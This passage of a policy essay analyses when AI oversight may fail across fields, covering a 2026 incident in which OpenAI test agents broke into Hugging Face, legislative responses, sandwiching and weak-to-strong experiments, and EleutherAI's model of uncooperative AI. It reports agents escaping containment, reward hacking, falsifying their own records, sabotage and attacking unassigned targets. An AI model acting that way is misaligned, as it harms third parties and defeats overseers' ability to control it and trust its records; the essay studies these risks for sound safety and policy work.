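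| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | No, because approvals continue as usual | Only once serious harm appears |
| Sudden: people experience a single moment | No | The failure is sudden, but its discovery may not be |
| Unexpected: it challenges what people believed | Hardly, since people expect software to have bugs | Yes, for most people |
| Attributed: people believe that AI caused it | Uncertain, because it may look like careless reviewing | Probably, once people compare fields |
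| Backlash: people want to restrain AI | Unlikely | Uncertain, because they may depend on AI too much |
| Response available: a remedy has advocates | Possible, if they prepare | Of little use, because nobody can check whether it works |

The backlash criterion may be the hardest for a gradual failure to meet. The obvious remedy for a company whose reviewers can't keep up is to hand more of the reviewing to AI, as the company that He and colleagues studied did. People could recognise the problem, correctly attribute it to AI, and still respond by relying on AI more.

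### Whether a failure can be both visible and early

Both parts of the trade-off in the table are weaker than they look. The table suggests that a gradual failure comes early enough to help but may interest only researchers, while a simultaneous failure gets everyone's attention too late.

If reviewers get gradually worse over two years, one published test or major outage could reveal the decline in a day. This is a reason to test reviewers regularly and publish the results, because otherwise the first event to draw attention to the decline might be an accident.

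If oversight fails in every field at once, people may find out only through the consequences. A bad program may break within weeks, but a badly drafted contract may cause no trouble for years, so the failures would at first seem to be happening one after another. A government might see software failing, assume that law and safety research were still sound, and start on a two-year plan. The first confirmed failure in any field is therefore a reason to test all the others immediately, beginning with the critical domain.

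The amount of harm doesn't determine how people respond. COVID killed millions, and researchers still dispute whether a laboratory leak started it. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that research to make viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted in August 2025. The Soviet satellite Sputnik harmed nobody in 1957, yet within a year Congress had passed a major law to fund science education. But Congress responded by speeding up, so Sputnik is a poor precedent for anyone who wants caution.

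Even a resignation can influence policy. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. Some responses don't need public alarm. US aviation regulators routinely investigate every plane crash in depth, and a regulator with similar powers could act on a gradual decline that never makes the news.

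### How quickly people responded to the July 2026 breach

Katten's briefing describes a breakout in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breakout is a useful test of response speed because it was sudden, striking and plainly due to AI.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time from OpenAI's detection |
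|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission | About 8 weeks before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue | 22 days before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 3 days before |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate | – |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | 2 days after |
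| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce a bill | 4 days after |
| 26 August | OpenAI and independent investigators publish reports | 5 weeks after |
| September | AI companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump | About 2 months after |
| 16 November | California files the first state lawsuit over the attacks | 4 months after |

OpenAI lost more time before 19 July than it took to respond afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling that repair didn't know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. A problem noticed by a reviewer doesn't serve as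 a warning until someone with authority understands it.

OpenAI and California give different accounts of the discovery. OpenAI (2026) says its security team found the unusual activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. No court has tested this allegation.

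OpenAI then acted quickly. By 28 July it had shut down the unreleased model mainly responsible, and it also delayed some training. In late August it was still pausing some model work and holding back its next major release. These steps needed no new law, but OpenAI could also end them whenever it chose.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, for an independent investigation. They published 91 pages on the same day as the company's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They took no payment and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, but nearly all their data came from one week in July. Their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour and excluded the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, according to *Brief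 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

After five weeks, policymakers therefore had independent evidence about the event but only OpenAI's word on whether its remedies would work. METR wants future investigations to cover that question and to trace misbehaviour back to the training that may have caused it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first. If a warning gives a government only a short time to act, waiting for the full investigation could use up much of that time.

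### What governments have done since

Congress produced a proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But it was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

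The bill also might not have covered the breach that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI was testing a model it hadn't released. The drafters may have been imprecise because they worked quickly, which is a reason to write a remedy before a failure happens and check it against several possible failures.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft from June, before the breach became public. In August, one member of Congress proposed adding rules on containing AI models during testing (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By November, one of the bill's two sponsors was rewriting it to expand incident reporting, and the other hadn't agreed to the changes. They also had to settle whether the federal law should override stricter state laws, a dispute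 unrelated to the breach. Advocates can lose months to such disagreements even when they have a documented failure and a ready bill.

State investigators had powers they could use immediately. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported in September that senators from both parties had also demanded information. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and other AI companies, but its inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so it is weak evidence of a response to the breach.

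The accord that the heads of six companies signed with Trump relies mainly on voluntary steps, such as internal and external safety audits. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will have a new chance to pass laws next year, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) identifies the slow pace of legislation as a likely obstacle. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, though some of them may dislike a nearby data centre and have no view on oversight.

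House members from both parties have also formed a group to assess AI incidents quickly and inform Congress. It could speed up the next response if companies report what happens. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after outside researchers had found them. California alleges that OpenAI had made public only 27 of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

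There are signs that OpenAI is learning. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that when another agent escaped its test environment on 20 September, OpenAI noticed within minutes but let the run continue for two hours until people intervened. Two hours is a poor response time for an agent at large, but it is far better than the weeks it took in the summer, and one would hope to see such improvement after any first failure.

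### What the breach shows about oversight

The breach was mainly a failure to contain AI agents and to act on signs of trouble. It didn't involve reviewers reading bad work and approving it, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff can still judge AI-written research. A politician who cites it as proof that oversight has failed is claiming something the evidence doesn't support.

OpenAI found that agents in at least one training run increasingly probed parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to use, and that training sometimes rewarded this. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software, but it copied the original and received a high reward. The reward didn't reflect the quality of the agent's work, but OpenAI doesn't suggest that a person had read the work and been fooled.

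The breach also shows that AI agents can damage the evidence people need afterwards. In more than 7% of the records the independent investigators examined, agents had deliberately made it look as if they had done something else. These were small, obvious tests. But in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, recalls that they discovered the falsification only on their second-to-last day, and that subtler versions would have been hard to rule out. An organisation that wants to reconstruct an oversight failure should store its records where the AI systems it studies can't alter them.

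The breach is close to a best case for response speed. Hugging Face had its own security team, noticed the intruder and told the public. Nobody is in that position when a flawed safety paper gets through review. People would probably take longer to find such a failure, agree that it was one, and persuade a legislature that it mattered.

### How long laws take

Even after a law passes, companies usually get time to prepare. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. It takes effect in January 2027, about a year after the signing and a year and a half after the vote. Illinois's SB 315 doesn't require audits until 2028, also more than a year after it became law.

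The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems were due two years later. The EU then postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, so a remedy can become law before people are able to apply it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would be much quicker, with rules due 90 days after enactment, though companies might need longer to comply. The table below compares these periods with the warning times estimated earlier from different rates of AI progress (16, 13, 10, 9, 8 and 5 months). The table assumes that a legislature takes six months to pass a new law, which is an invented figure.

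| What is in place when people detect the first failure | Response time | Warning times that are long enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the new law gives companies a year to prepare | 18 months | None |
| Nothing, but the new law takes effect after 90 days | 9 months | 3 of 6, with a fourth exactly equal |
| A law that lets a regulator write rules within 90 days | 3 months | All 6 |
| Rules that take effect as soon as a test shows failure | Under 1 month | All 6 |

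A legislature that starts from scratch will probably be too late unless it acts unusually fast. Six months may be optimistic, since the AI Kill Switch Act had spent four months in committee. Warning times could be much shorter if safety research is among the first fields where oversight fails.

Companies can add to the delay by waiting to disclose a failure. The warning times allow four months for somebody to notice the first failure. If a company then waits three months to disclose it, a government with eight months of warning has only five. Reporting rules are therefore worth having early, even before anyone knows which other rules are necessary.

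### Whether to wait for evidence

Policymakers who act before there is good evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for it, they may act too late. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma".

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should rest on scientific evidence and help produce it, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting independent researchers. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry more about demanding too much proof. They argue that a high standard of evidence leads people to neglect risks that are hard to document, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They think regulation should first aim to bring evidence to light.

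Both papers favour rules that reveal problems, so they agree more than their titles suggest. They leave open how long a government should wait before it restricts AI development or use. A simple calculation shows why the wait should depend on whether oversight fails in different domains at different times or in all of them at once.

Suppose that acting now costs c and fully prevents the harm. There is a probability p that the risk is real, and if it is, doing nothing costs H. If the government waits, there is a probability d that clear evidence of a real risk arrives in time, in which case it acts then and pays c. Waiting is cheaper on average if

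p × [d × c + (1 − d) × H] < c

With invented values of 10% for p, 100 for H and 5 for c, waiting has a lower expected loss than acting now only if d is above about 53%. If failures are widely staggered and people look for them, d might be 80%, and the expected loss from waiting is 2.4, compared with 5 from acting now. If failures are simultaneous, d is close to zero and the expected loss from waiting is about 10. People who agree about the size of the risk can therefore disagree about waiting if they expect different amounts of warning.

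The calculation also supports what the two papers agree on. If reporting rules and planted-error tests raised d from 20% to 80%, the loss from the better choice would fall from 5 to 2.4. These measures would be worth up to 2.6, even though they restrict nothing.

Waiting is riskier with oversight failure than with most hazards. People usually expect evidence to improve with time, but here it may get worse, and the experts who would assess it may be losing their ability to do so.

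### Why people may disagree about what they saw

Another objection to waiting for a warning shot is that people have to interpret an incident as one. A near miss, by definition, does little lasting damage, so one person can conclude that disaster was close while another concludes that the danger was exaggerated. If developers patch each fault and carry on, people may get used to incidents that would have alarmed them a year before. A promise to act after a warning shot therefore means little unless it specifies what would count as one.

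The Hugging Face breach, for example, has been interpreted in at least three ways. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" and concluded that safeguards must keep ahead of what models can do. The California Attorney General dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blames a company for testing dangerous models carelessly. Cotra places the breach more than halfway between the cheating by AI agents that people knew of six months earlier and an AI takeover, and doubts that there will be another warning as clear. These interpretations support better engineering, legal liability and much more urgent action on AI, respectively. The evidence doesn't settle which is right, although carelessness and dangerous agents could both be part of the explanation.

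The objection is weaker when people decide beforehand what will count as evidence of failure. If a laboratory announces that a catch rate below 80% means its reviewers are failing, and the rate in the next round is 70%, critics can still attack the test, but it is harder for them to say that nothing happened.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

An *if-then commitment* sets out in advance what evidence will trigger a response and what that response will be. Karnofsky (2024) described the approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Usually, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are missing. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

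The same form would suit oversight. A laboratory might promise that if its reviewers catch fewer than 80% of planted errors in two successive rounds, it will stop using AI-written safety research in decisions about releasing models until the rate recovers. Commitments can also link domains. For example, the laboratory could commit to testing its safety reviewers within a month if oversight fails in software. It could then act on the first failure without a new debate about what that failure means.

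These promises save time only if people keep them. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards weren't adequate. It removed the pledge in February 2026, and under its new policy it wouldn't pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company that stops alone may fall behind, so its incentive to abandon such a promise is strongest when the promise starts to matter. The pauses at OpenAI five months later show that companies will sometimes stop after a frightening event, but a gradual loss of oversight may never cause one.

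A legal commitment is harder to withdraw, and the AI Kill Switch Act would create one. A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days, the government could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But the Act excludes structured tests from covered incidents, and a badly chosen condition like this can make even a strong response useless.

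The condition also has to be measurable while oversight is failing, such as the catch rate for planted errors. It would make sense for someone outside the company to choose the errors and run the test, since a bad result would hurt the company.

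## How to produce warnings before oversight fails

A commitment tied to the rate at which oversight catches problems gives no warning if that rate falls in every field within the same few months. To get a warning sooner, researchers can make oversight fail on a small scale while experts can still recognize the failure. Developers can also release new abilities in stages or slow down, so that real failures are more spread out over time.

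### Weakening the overseers on purpose

Sandwiching imitates an oversight failure by replacing expert reviewers with people who know less. Bowman and colleagues set out the procedure in 2022:

1. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than most people but less than experts.
2. Non-experts supervise the model with the method under test. They get no help from experts, not even from material that experts have written.
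3. They stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well.
4. Experts grade the result and compare it with what the model does under their own supervision.
5. Researchers improve the method and repeat the cycle until non-experts succeed on the first attempt.

The third step matters most for early warning. If the non-experts are convinced and the experts then find serious errors, the researchers have a silent failure they can study safely.

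Bowman and colleagues left this step out of their own experiment. They revealed the right answer after each question, so participants never had to decide for themselves whether their method worked. One task used exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. The other used questions about a short story of about 5,000 words. The story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

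| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The figures for people come from only four participants per task, because Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group of five for doing better alone than the model did. The participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote reached 99% confidence, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the reading questions.

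A later reanalysis, *Confirmation bias*, makes the result on exam questions less encouraging. It found that participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model can answer every question they can.

The newest large human study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested debate in experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

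The gain is real but small in practice, since guessing would give 50% accuracy. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, and letting people discuss the debate first did not raise it further. People who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample.

The comparison with a single adviser also overstates the benefit of debate, because in most such experiments, including this one, the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real model usually gives its best answer, which is often right. *Confirmation bias* reports that, as of July 2025, no published test was known in which human judges using an oversight method did better than human judges who only consulted a modern frontier model of this kind.

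### What a weakened overseer can imitate

Researchers can weaken overseers in ways that imitate different causes of failure. Choosing people with less expertise imitates work that is too hard for the overseer, giving them less time imitates work that arrives too fast, and hiding information from them imitates oversight of an AI system that has read more than its reviewer.

Evidence that debate helps when the judge can't see a text is weak evidence that it would help when the work is too hard for the judge. Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments in which debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question directly. A debater can make up for a hidden text by quoting it, but a quotation doesn't help a judge who can't follow the argument.

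Hidden texts are better for showing how oversight fails. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which many human judges went wrong because a single adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Reviewers in any field could learn to watch for obscured evidence.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software. The non-expert is a user who can neither fully describe the software they want nor reliably check the result. An expert who took no part then judges how closely the result matches what the user wanted. This task is more like ordinary work than a multiple-choice exam is.

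All these designs need somebody who can grade the outcome, which is a serious problem for the conceptual part of AI safety research. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether the next model is scheming. Splitting the question into smaller ones may help, but some of those will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree. In those cases, a sandwiching test can't establish that the non-experts were wrong.

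### Weak models in place of people

Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a weak AI model to play the overseer. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, a method known as weak-to-strong generalization. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The teacher is the weak model, the student is the strong model trained on the teacher's answers, and the ceiling is the strong model trained on correct answers. If, for example, the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has closed half the gap between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. Burns and colleagues found that students generally did better than their teachers, but not as well as if they had been trained on correct answers.

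Later work found conditions in which this fails. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) had weak models label data unlike their training data. In 11 of 19 tests with corrupted images, the stronger model trained on those labels did worse than the weak model that supplied them. Human reviewers could face a similar problem when AI systems produce kinds of work that no reviewer has seen before.

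*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training a model on easy tasks helps less and less as the test tasks get harder, which challenges earlier claims that such training carries over well to hard tasks. A developer whose reviewers can judge only easy tasks therefore shouldn't assume that the model's good behaviour will extend to hard ones.

Weak models may also be poor substitutes for human judges. Carro and colleagues had several AI models judge debates without assigning the models any prior beliefs. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. A laboratory that tested debate only on AI judges could conclude that debate makes people more accurate or less accurate, depending on which model it chose. Tests with AI judges can find problems cheaply, but laboratories have to confirm the results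 with human judges.

### Running the same test in many fields

The two least certain inputs to the warning time are the order in which oversight will fail and the ratio between reviewers' limits in different fields. Researchers could estimate both by running the same test in many fields at once. The design below is an inference from the experiments described so far.

Suppose a laboratory plants errors in AI work on tasks of different lengths, gives the work to experts in four fields to check, and sets 80% as the lowest acceptable share of errors caught. All the figures are invented.

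| Field | 4-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks | 64-hour tasks | Length at which the catch rate reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual AI safety research | 85% | 75% | 62% | 8 hours |
| Software | 90% | 80% | 68% | 16 hours |
| Mathematics | 92% | 85% | 75% | 32 hours |
| Law | 94% | 89% | 80% | 64 hours |

The limits differ by a factor of 8, or three doublings. If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every four months, oversight fails in these domains over the course of a year. It fails first in the critical domain, so the other failures would come too late to give any warning. The laboratory would learn this before depending on such a warning.

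The same set-up can reveal shared causes of failure. The laboratory could double every reviewer's workload, or give all of them the same AI assistant, and measure the effect on catch rates. If catch rates fall by similar amounts in every field, the heavier workload or shared assistant could make oversight fail in many fields at once. If doubling the workload lowers lawyers' catch rate by 20 percentage points and mathematicians' by two, overload is more likely to make oversight fail at different times in different fields.

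The test would be expensive. With 100 planted errors for each of the 12 combinations of field and task length, the laboratory needs 1,200 errors. If only one piece in a hundred contained an error, experts would have to review 120,000 pieces. The laboratory would therefore have to plant errors more densely and accept inflated catch rates. The fields might still come out in the right order if the inflation is about the same in each.

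Long tasks are another difficulty. Where AI systems can't yet complete 64-hour tasks, the laboratory has to use human work or give reviewers less time on shorter tasks. The figures for the most distant failures are therefore the least reliable.

### Auditing old models with new tools

Auditors can use weakened overseers to simulate future oversight, but they can also learn what past audits missed. To do this, they keep an old model and test it again with better tools. Any new misbehaviour they find is something the first audit missed.

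EleutherAI put this into a mathematical model in 2026. The share of misbehaviour that auditors can observe is

O = m / (m + e)

where m is the stock of monitoring methods and e is the stock of ways in which misbehaviour escapes them. For an old model, e stays fixed while m grows. EleutherAI's central estimate is that 5% of AI work today is uncooperative, meaning that it makes later systems harder to oversee, and that auditors see half of it. The observed rate is then 2.5%. If m doubles, a new audit of the same model would find 3.3%, and if m grows to nine times its original size, 4.5%. As the results level off near 5%, auditors can conclude that their first audit caught about half.

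Some evidence supports the first part of this pattern. EleutherAI compared Anthropic's reports on successive models and found that a given older model tended to get worse misbehaviour scores as the audit improved. But the AI systems that did the scoring also changed each time, the scores aren't rates, and EleutherAI had to read them off bar charts.

An organisation could apply the same logic to human review by using the best current tools to recheck programs, contracts and safety papers that its reviewers approved a year ago. If the new tools find many more errors in one field than in another, reviewers in that field were probably closer to failure than anyone realised. The results would arrive a year late but would cover every field where the organisation had kept the work.

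Auditors need to preserve the old models, the old tests and the conditions in which people used the models. This is hard because AI agents often search the web, and the web changes. It can also be misleading when audits stop finding new problems, since this can happen either because there are none left to find or because the auditors have stopped getting better.

#### What EleutherAI's model predicts

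EleutherAI used the model to study whether oversight can keep up once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Cooperative AI systems help people find and fix misbehaviour, but they also produce some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative work tends to lead to more of the same in later systems and to weaken monitoring.

With the central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25% of all AI work. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Roughly tripling the monitoring, fixing known problems six times as fast, or halving the leakage would keep the share below 10%.

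The model also shows how useful a warning sign is. EleutherAI ran it many times with different plausible inputs, and 35% of the runs stayed below the 10% line. EleutherAI then looked at the point where AI systems contribute as much as people to AI development.

| Observed misbehaviour compared with today | Runs that end well, judged when AI matches the human contribution | Runs that end well, judged when AI contributes five times as much |
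|---|---|---|
| The same or lower | 60% | 79% |
| Higher | 29% | 22% |

A high level of observed misbehaviour justifies alarm, because many bad paths don't resemble any good one. A low level justifies only a little relief. It can't show that things are going well, because each good path has a similar bad one that stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely. Sudden failures are easier to see than gradual ones, because uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding.

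EleutherAI acknowledges several weaknesses in the model. It treats all misbehaviour as able to reproduce itself, which isn't true today. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. The model also holds leakage constant, assumes that corrections never hit cooperative work by mistake, and bases several of its most important inputs on weak evidence. The 25% figure is best read as a sign that failure is plausible. The finding that good and bad paths can look alike is more useful to a planner, because it doesn't depend on one central estimate.

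The model concerns uncooperative AI, so it doesn't directly cover honest mistakes that reviewers miss. But the point about low readings probably applies to those too, since reviewers who miss more errors also report fewer.

### Releasing a capability in stages

A developer can release a new AI ability to a few users, or in one field, before releasing it everywhere, so that any failure happens on a small scale first.

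OpenAI did this with the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as "Critical" for cyber risk under its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full functions. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access later.

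Testing a model without its usual restrictions can reveal behavior that most users never see. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of simulated runs. An earlier OpenAI model had done so in 6.3%.

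OpenAI restricted Astra to prevent misuse. A developer using staging to reveal oversight failures would instead start in a field where people can quickly establish whether the work is correct, such as software. It would test the reviewers there and move to the next field only if the share of problems they caught stayed above a minimum set in advance.

A staged release spreads out only the failures that happen in use. During training, people and automated systems score a model's programs, legal documents and research within the same few months. If they reward bad work in all three areas, the model will have learned to produce it before release, and staging will affect only which customers encounter it first.

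Staging can also put the fields in the wrong order, because AI companies' own safety researchers may rely on a new model before its release. EleutherAI suggests that companies use only older, better-tested systems for AI development, a remedy it calls slightly unusual. This would delay the failure in the critical domain, but companies would lose some of the speed they build these systems to gain, so few are likely to do it voluntarily.

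### Slowing development

Slower AI progress lengthens the gaps between failures but not the delay in detecting them. In the base case used earlier, a 12-month gap and a four-month delay leave eight months of warning. If progress were half as fast, the gap would be 24 months and the warning 20 months. That would be enough for a legislature that needs 18 months to pass a law and bring it into force, but not for one that needs two years.

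The value of a temporary pause depends on when it comes. A six-month pause before the first failure postpones every failure equally and leaves the warning at eight months, although people can use the extra time to prepare. The same pause after people detect the first failure raises the warning to 14 months. This is a reason to agree on a pause in advance and begin it only when a test shows failure.

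In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, called for slower AI progress. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. Outside evaluators could shorten the detection delay even if nobody slows down, but only the other two steps would widen the gaps.

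There are several arguments against slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump said that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". EleutherAI, which favours more investment in safety, notes that controls on AI could sacrifice large benefits, and that halting all development would require concentrating power in a regulator.

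Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can delay one model, but not that every company would delay when oversight starts to fail. The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer, but it is a stronger objection to a permanent power to stop development than to a short pause with a published trigger.

A slowdown may also achieve less than its supporters hope. In EleutherAI's model, fast and slow AI development follow the same path and reach the same uncooperative share, only on different dates. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to do more monitoring for each step of AI progress, or to pass laws they couldn't have passed otherwise. A pause in training also doesn't stop companies from using existing models more, so the volume could still overwhelm reviewers.

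### Whether artificial warnings can be trusted

The main objection to all these tests is that they may not resemble the real failure. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a weakened human overseeing today's model is in a different situation from a capable human overseeing a much stronger model.

Test conditions affect behaviour. EleutherAI cites audits by Google DeepMind in which Gemini models sabotaged about 2–3% of simulated coding and research runs. When the auditors made the scenarios more natural, the rate dropped to fractions of a percent. The artificial tests made these models look worse than they would in use, but tests could just as well make a model look better if it had learned to pass them.

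A model's ability to recognise tests is less of a problem when testing reviewers than when testing models. A laboratory can plant errors in work that an AI system has already finished, so the system has no test to recognise. Researchers can also make a model mislead people instead of waiting for it to do so by itself. Bowman and colleagues point out that debate forces even a well-behaved model to argue for wrong answers as convincingly as it can.

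The difference between a weak human and a strong AI is more troubling. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, people answered correctly in 72 conversations about questions the model had originally got wrong. In 40 of them, they had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from different questions, or both. A stronger model may contradict itself less, and a deceptive one could take care not to. Reviewers who rely on contradictions would then lose their best method, even though their own ability hadn't changed.

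The best reply is that the tests can be useful without being perfect imitations. If weakened reviewers fail against today's model, that is a good reason to worry that full-strength reviewers will fail against the next one. A pass is much weaker evidence that oversight will hold. A planner mainly needs to know the order in which oversight will fail across fields, and the tests could get that order right even if every estimated date is wrong.

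Researchers can test whether weakening reviewers shows the order in which fields will fail. In 2026, a laboratory could give reviewers in several fields half their usual time to check a current model's work, then rank the fields by catch rate. A year later, it would give reviewers their full time with a newer model and rank the fields again. If the rankings match, weakened reviewers are a reasonable guide to which field will fail next, at least for one more generation of models. If they don't match, the laboratory should stop basing plans on the weakened reviewers' rankings. The test takes a year, so it won't be much use unless it starts well before oversight is struggling in any field.

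## How to divide research effort when the timing is unknown

A laboratory that tests whether weakened reviewers can predict the order of failures has to wait a year for the answer. Meanwhile, it has to decide how to divide its effort between work on oversight methods that could apply in any field and learning from whichever field fails first.

### What each case favours

If oversight fails at different times in different domains, researchers should study the first domain to fail, then build domain-specific fixes in the order the domains run into trouble. It also makes sense to keep money in reserve, because nobody knows beforehand which domain will need it.

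If oversight fails in all domains at once, people have to finish the useful work beforehand. Money held in reserve would be spent too late, and a fix for one field helps only that field. It is better to invest in methods that don't depend on the subject, such as debate, and in research that people can check without waiting for a real failure. Laboratories can also remove causes of failure that fields share, for example by using different AI reviewers in different fields. They would also need to protect the critical domain before it shows any sign of trouble, perhaps by keeping their best experts on conceptual safety research.

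Planted-error tests and good records help in both cases, so they should come first. The harder choice is about the rest of the budget.

### An example with invented values

Suppose a laboratory can fund two kinds of work. *General work* is developing methods in advance that apply across domains. *Failure study* is examining the first domain where oversight fails and using the findings to develop fixes.

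| | Value if failures are staggered | Value if failures are simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| General work | 50 | 40 |
| Failure study | 80 | 5 |

General work is worth a little less if oversight fails in all domains at once, because nobody gets a chance to correct mistakes in it. Studying failures is worth almost nothing in that case, because people would learn from them only after oversight had failed everywhere.

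If p is the probability that failures are staggered, general work is worth 40 + 10p on average and failure study is worth 5 + 75p. Failure study is better only if p is above 35/65, or about 54%. A laboratory that had to put everything into one kind of work would switch from general work to failure study at that point.

Most laboratories can split their budget, though, and the first million usually buys more than the tenth because researchers start with the most promising projects. Suppose that the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the money, so that four times the money buys twice the value. If g and f are the average values of general work and failure study, and x is the share of the budget for general work, the total value is

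g√x + f√(1 − x)

This is highest when x = g²/(g² + f²).

| Chance that failures are staggered | g | f | Best share for general work | Value of the best split | Value of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42 | 20 | 82% | 46.5 | 43.8 |
| 50% | 45 | 42.5 | 53% | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| 80% | 48 | 65 | 35% | 80.8 | 79.9 |

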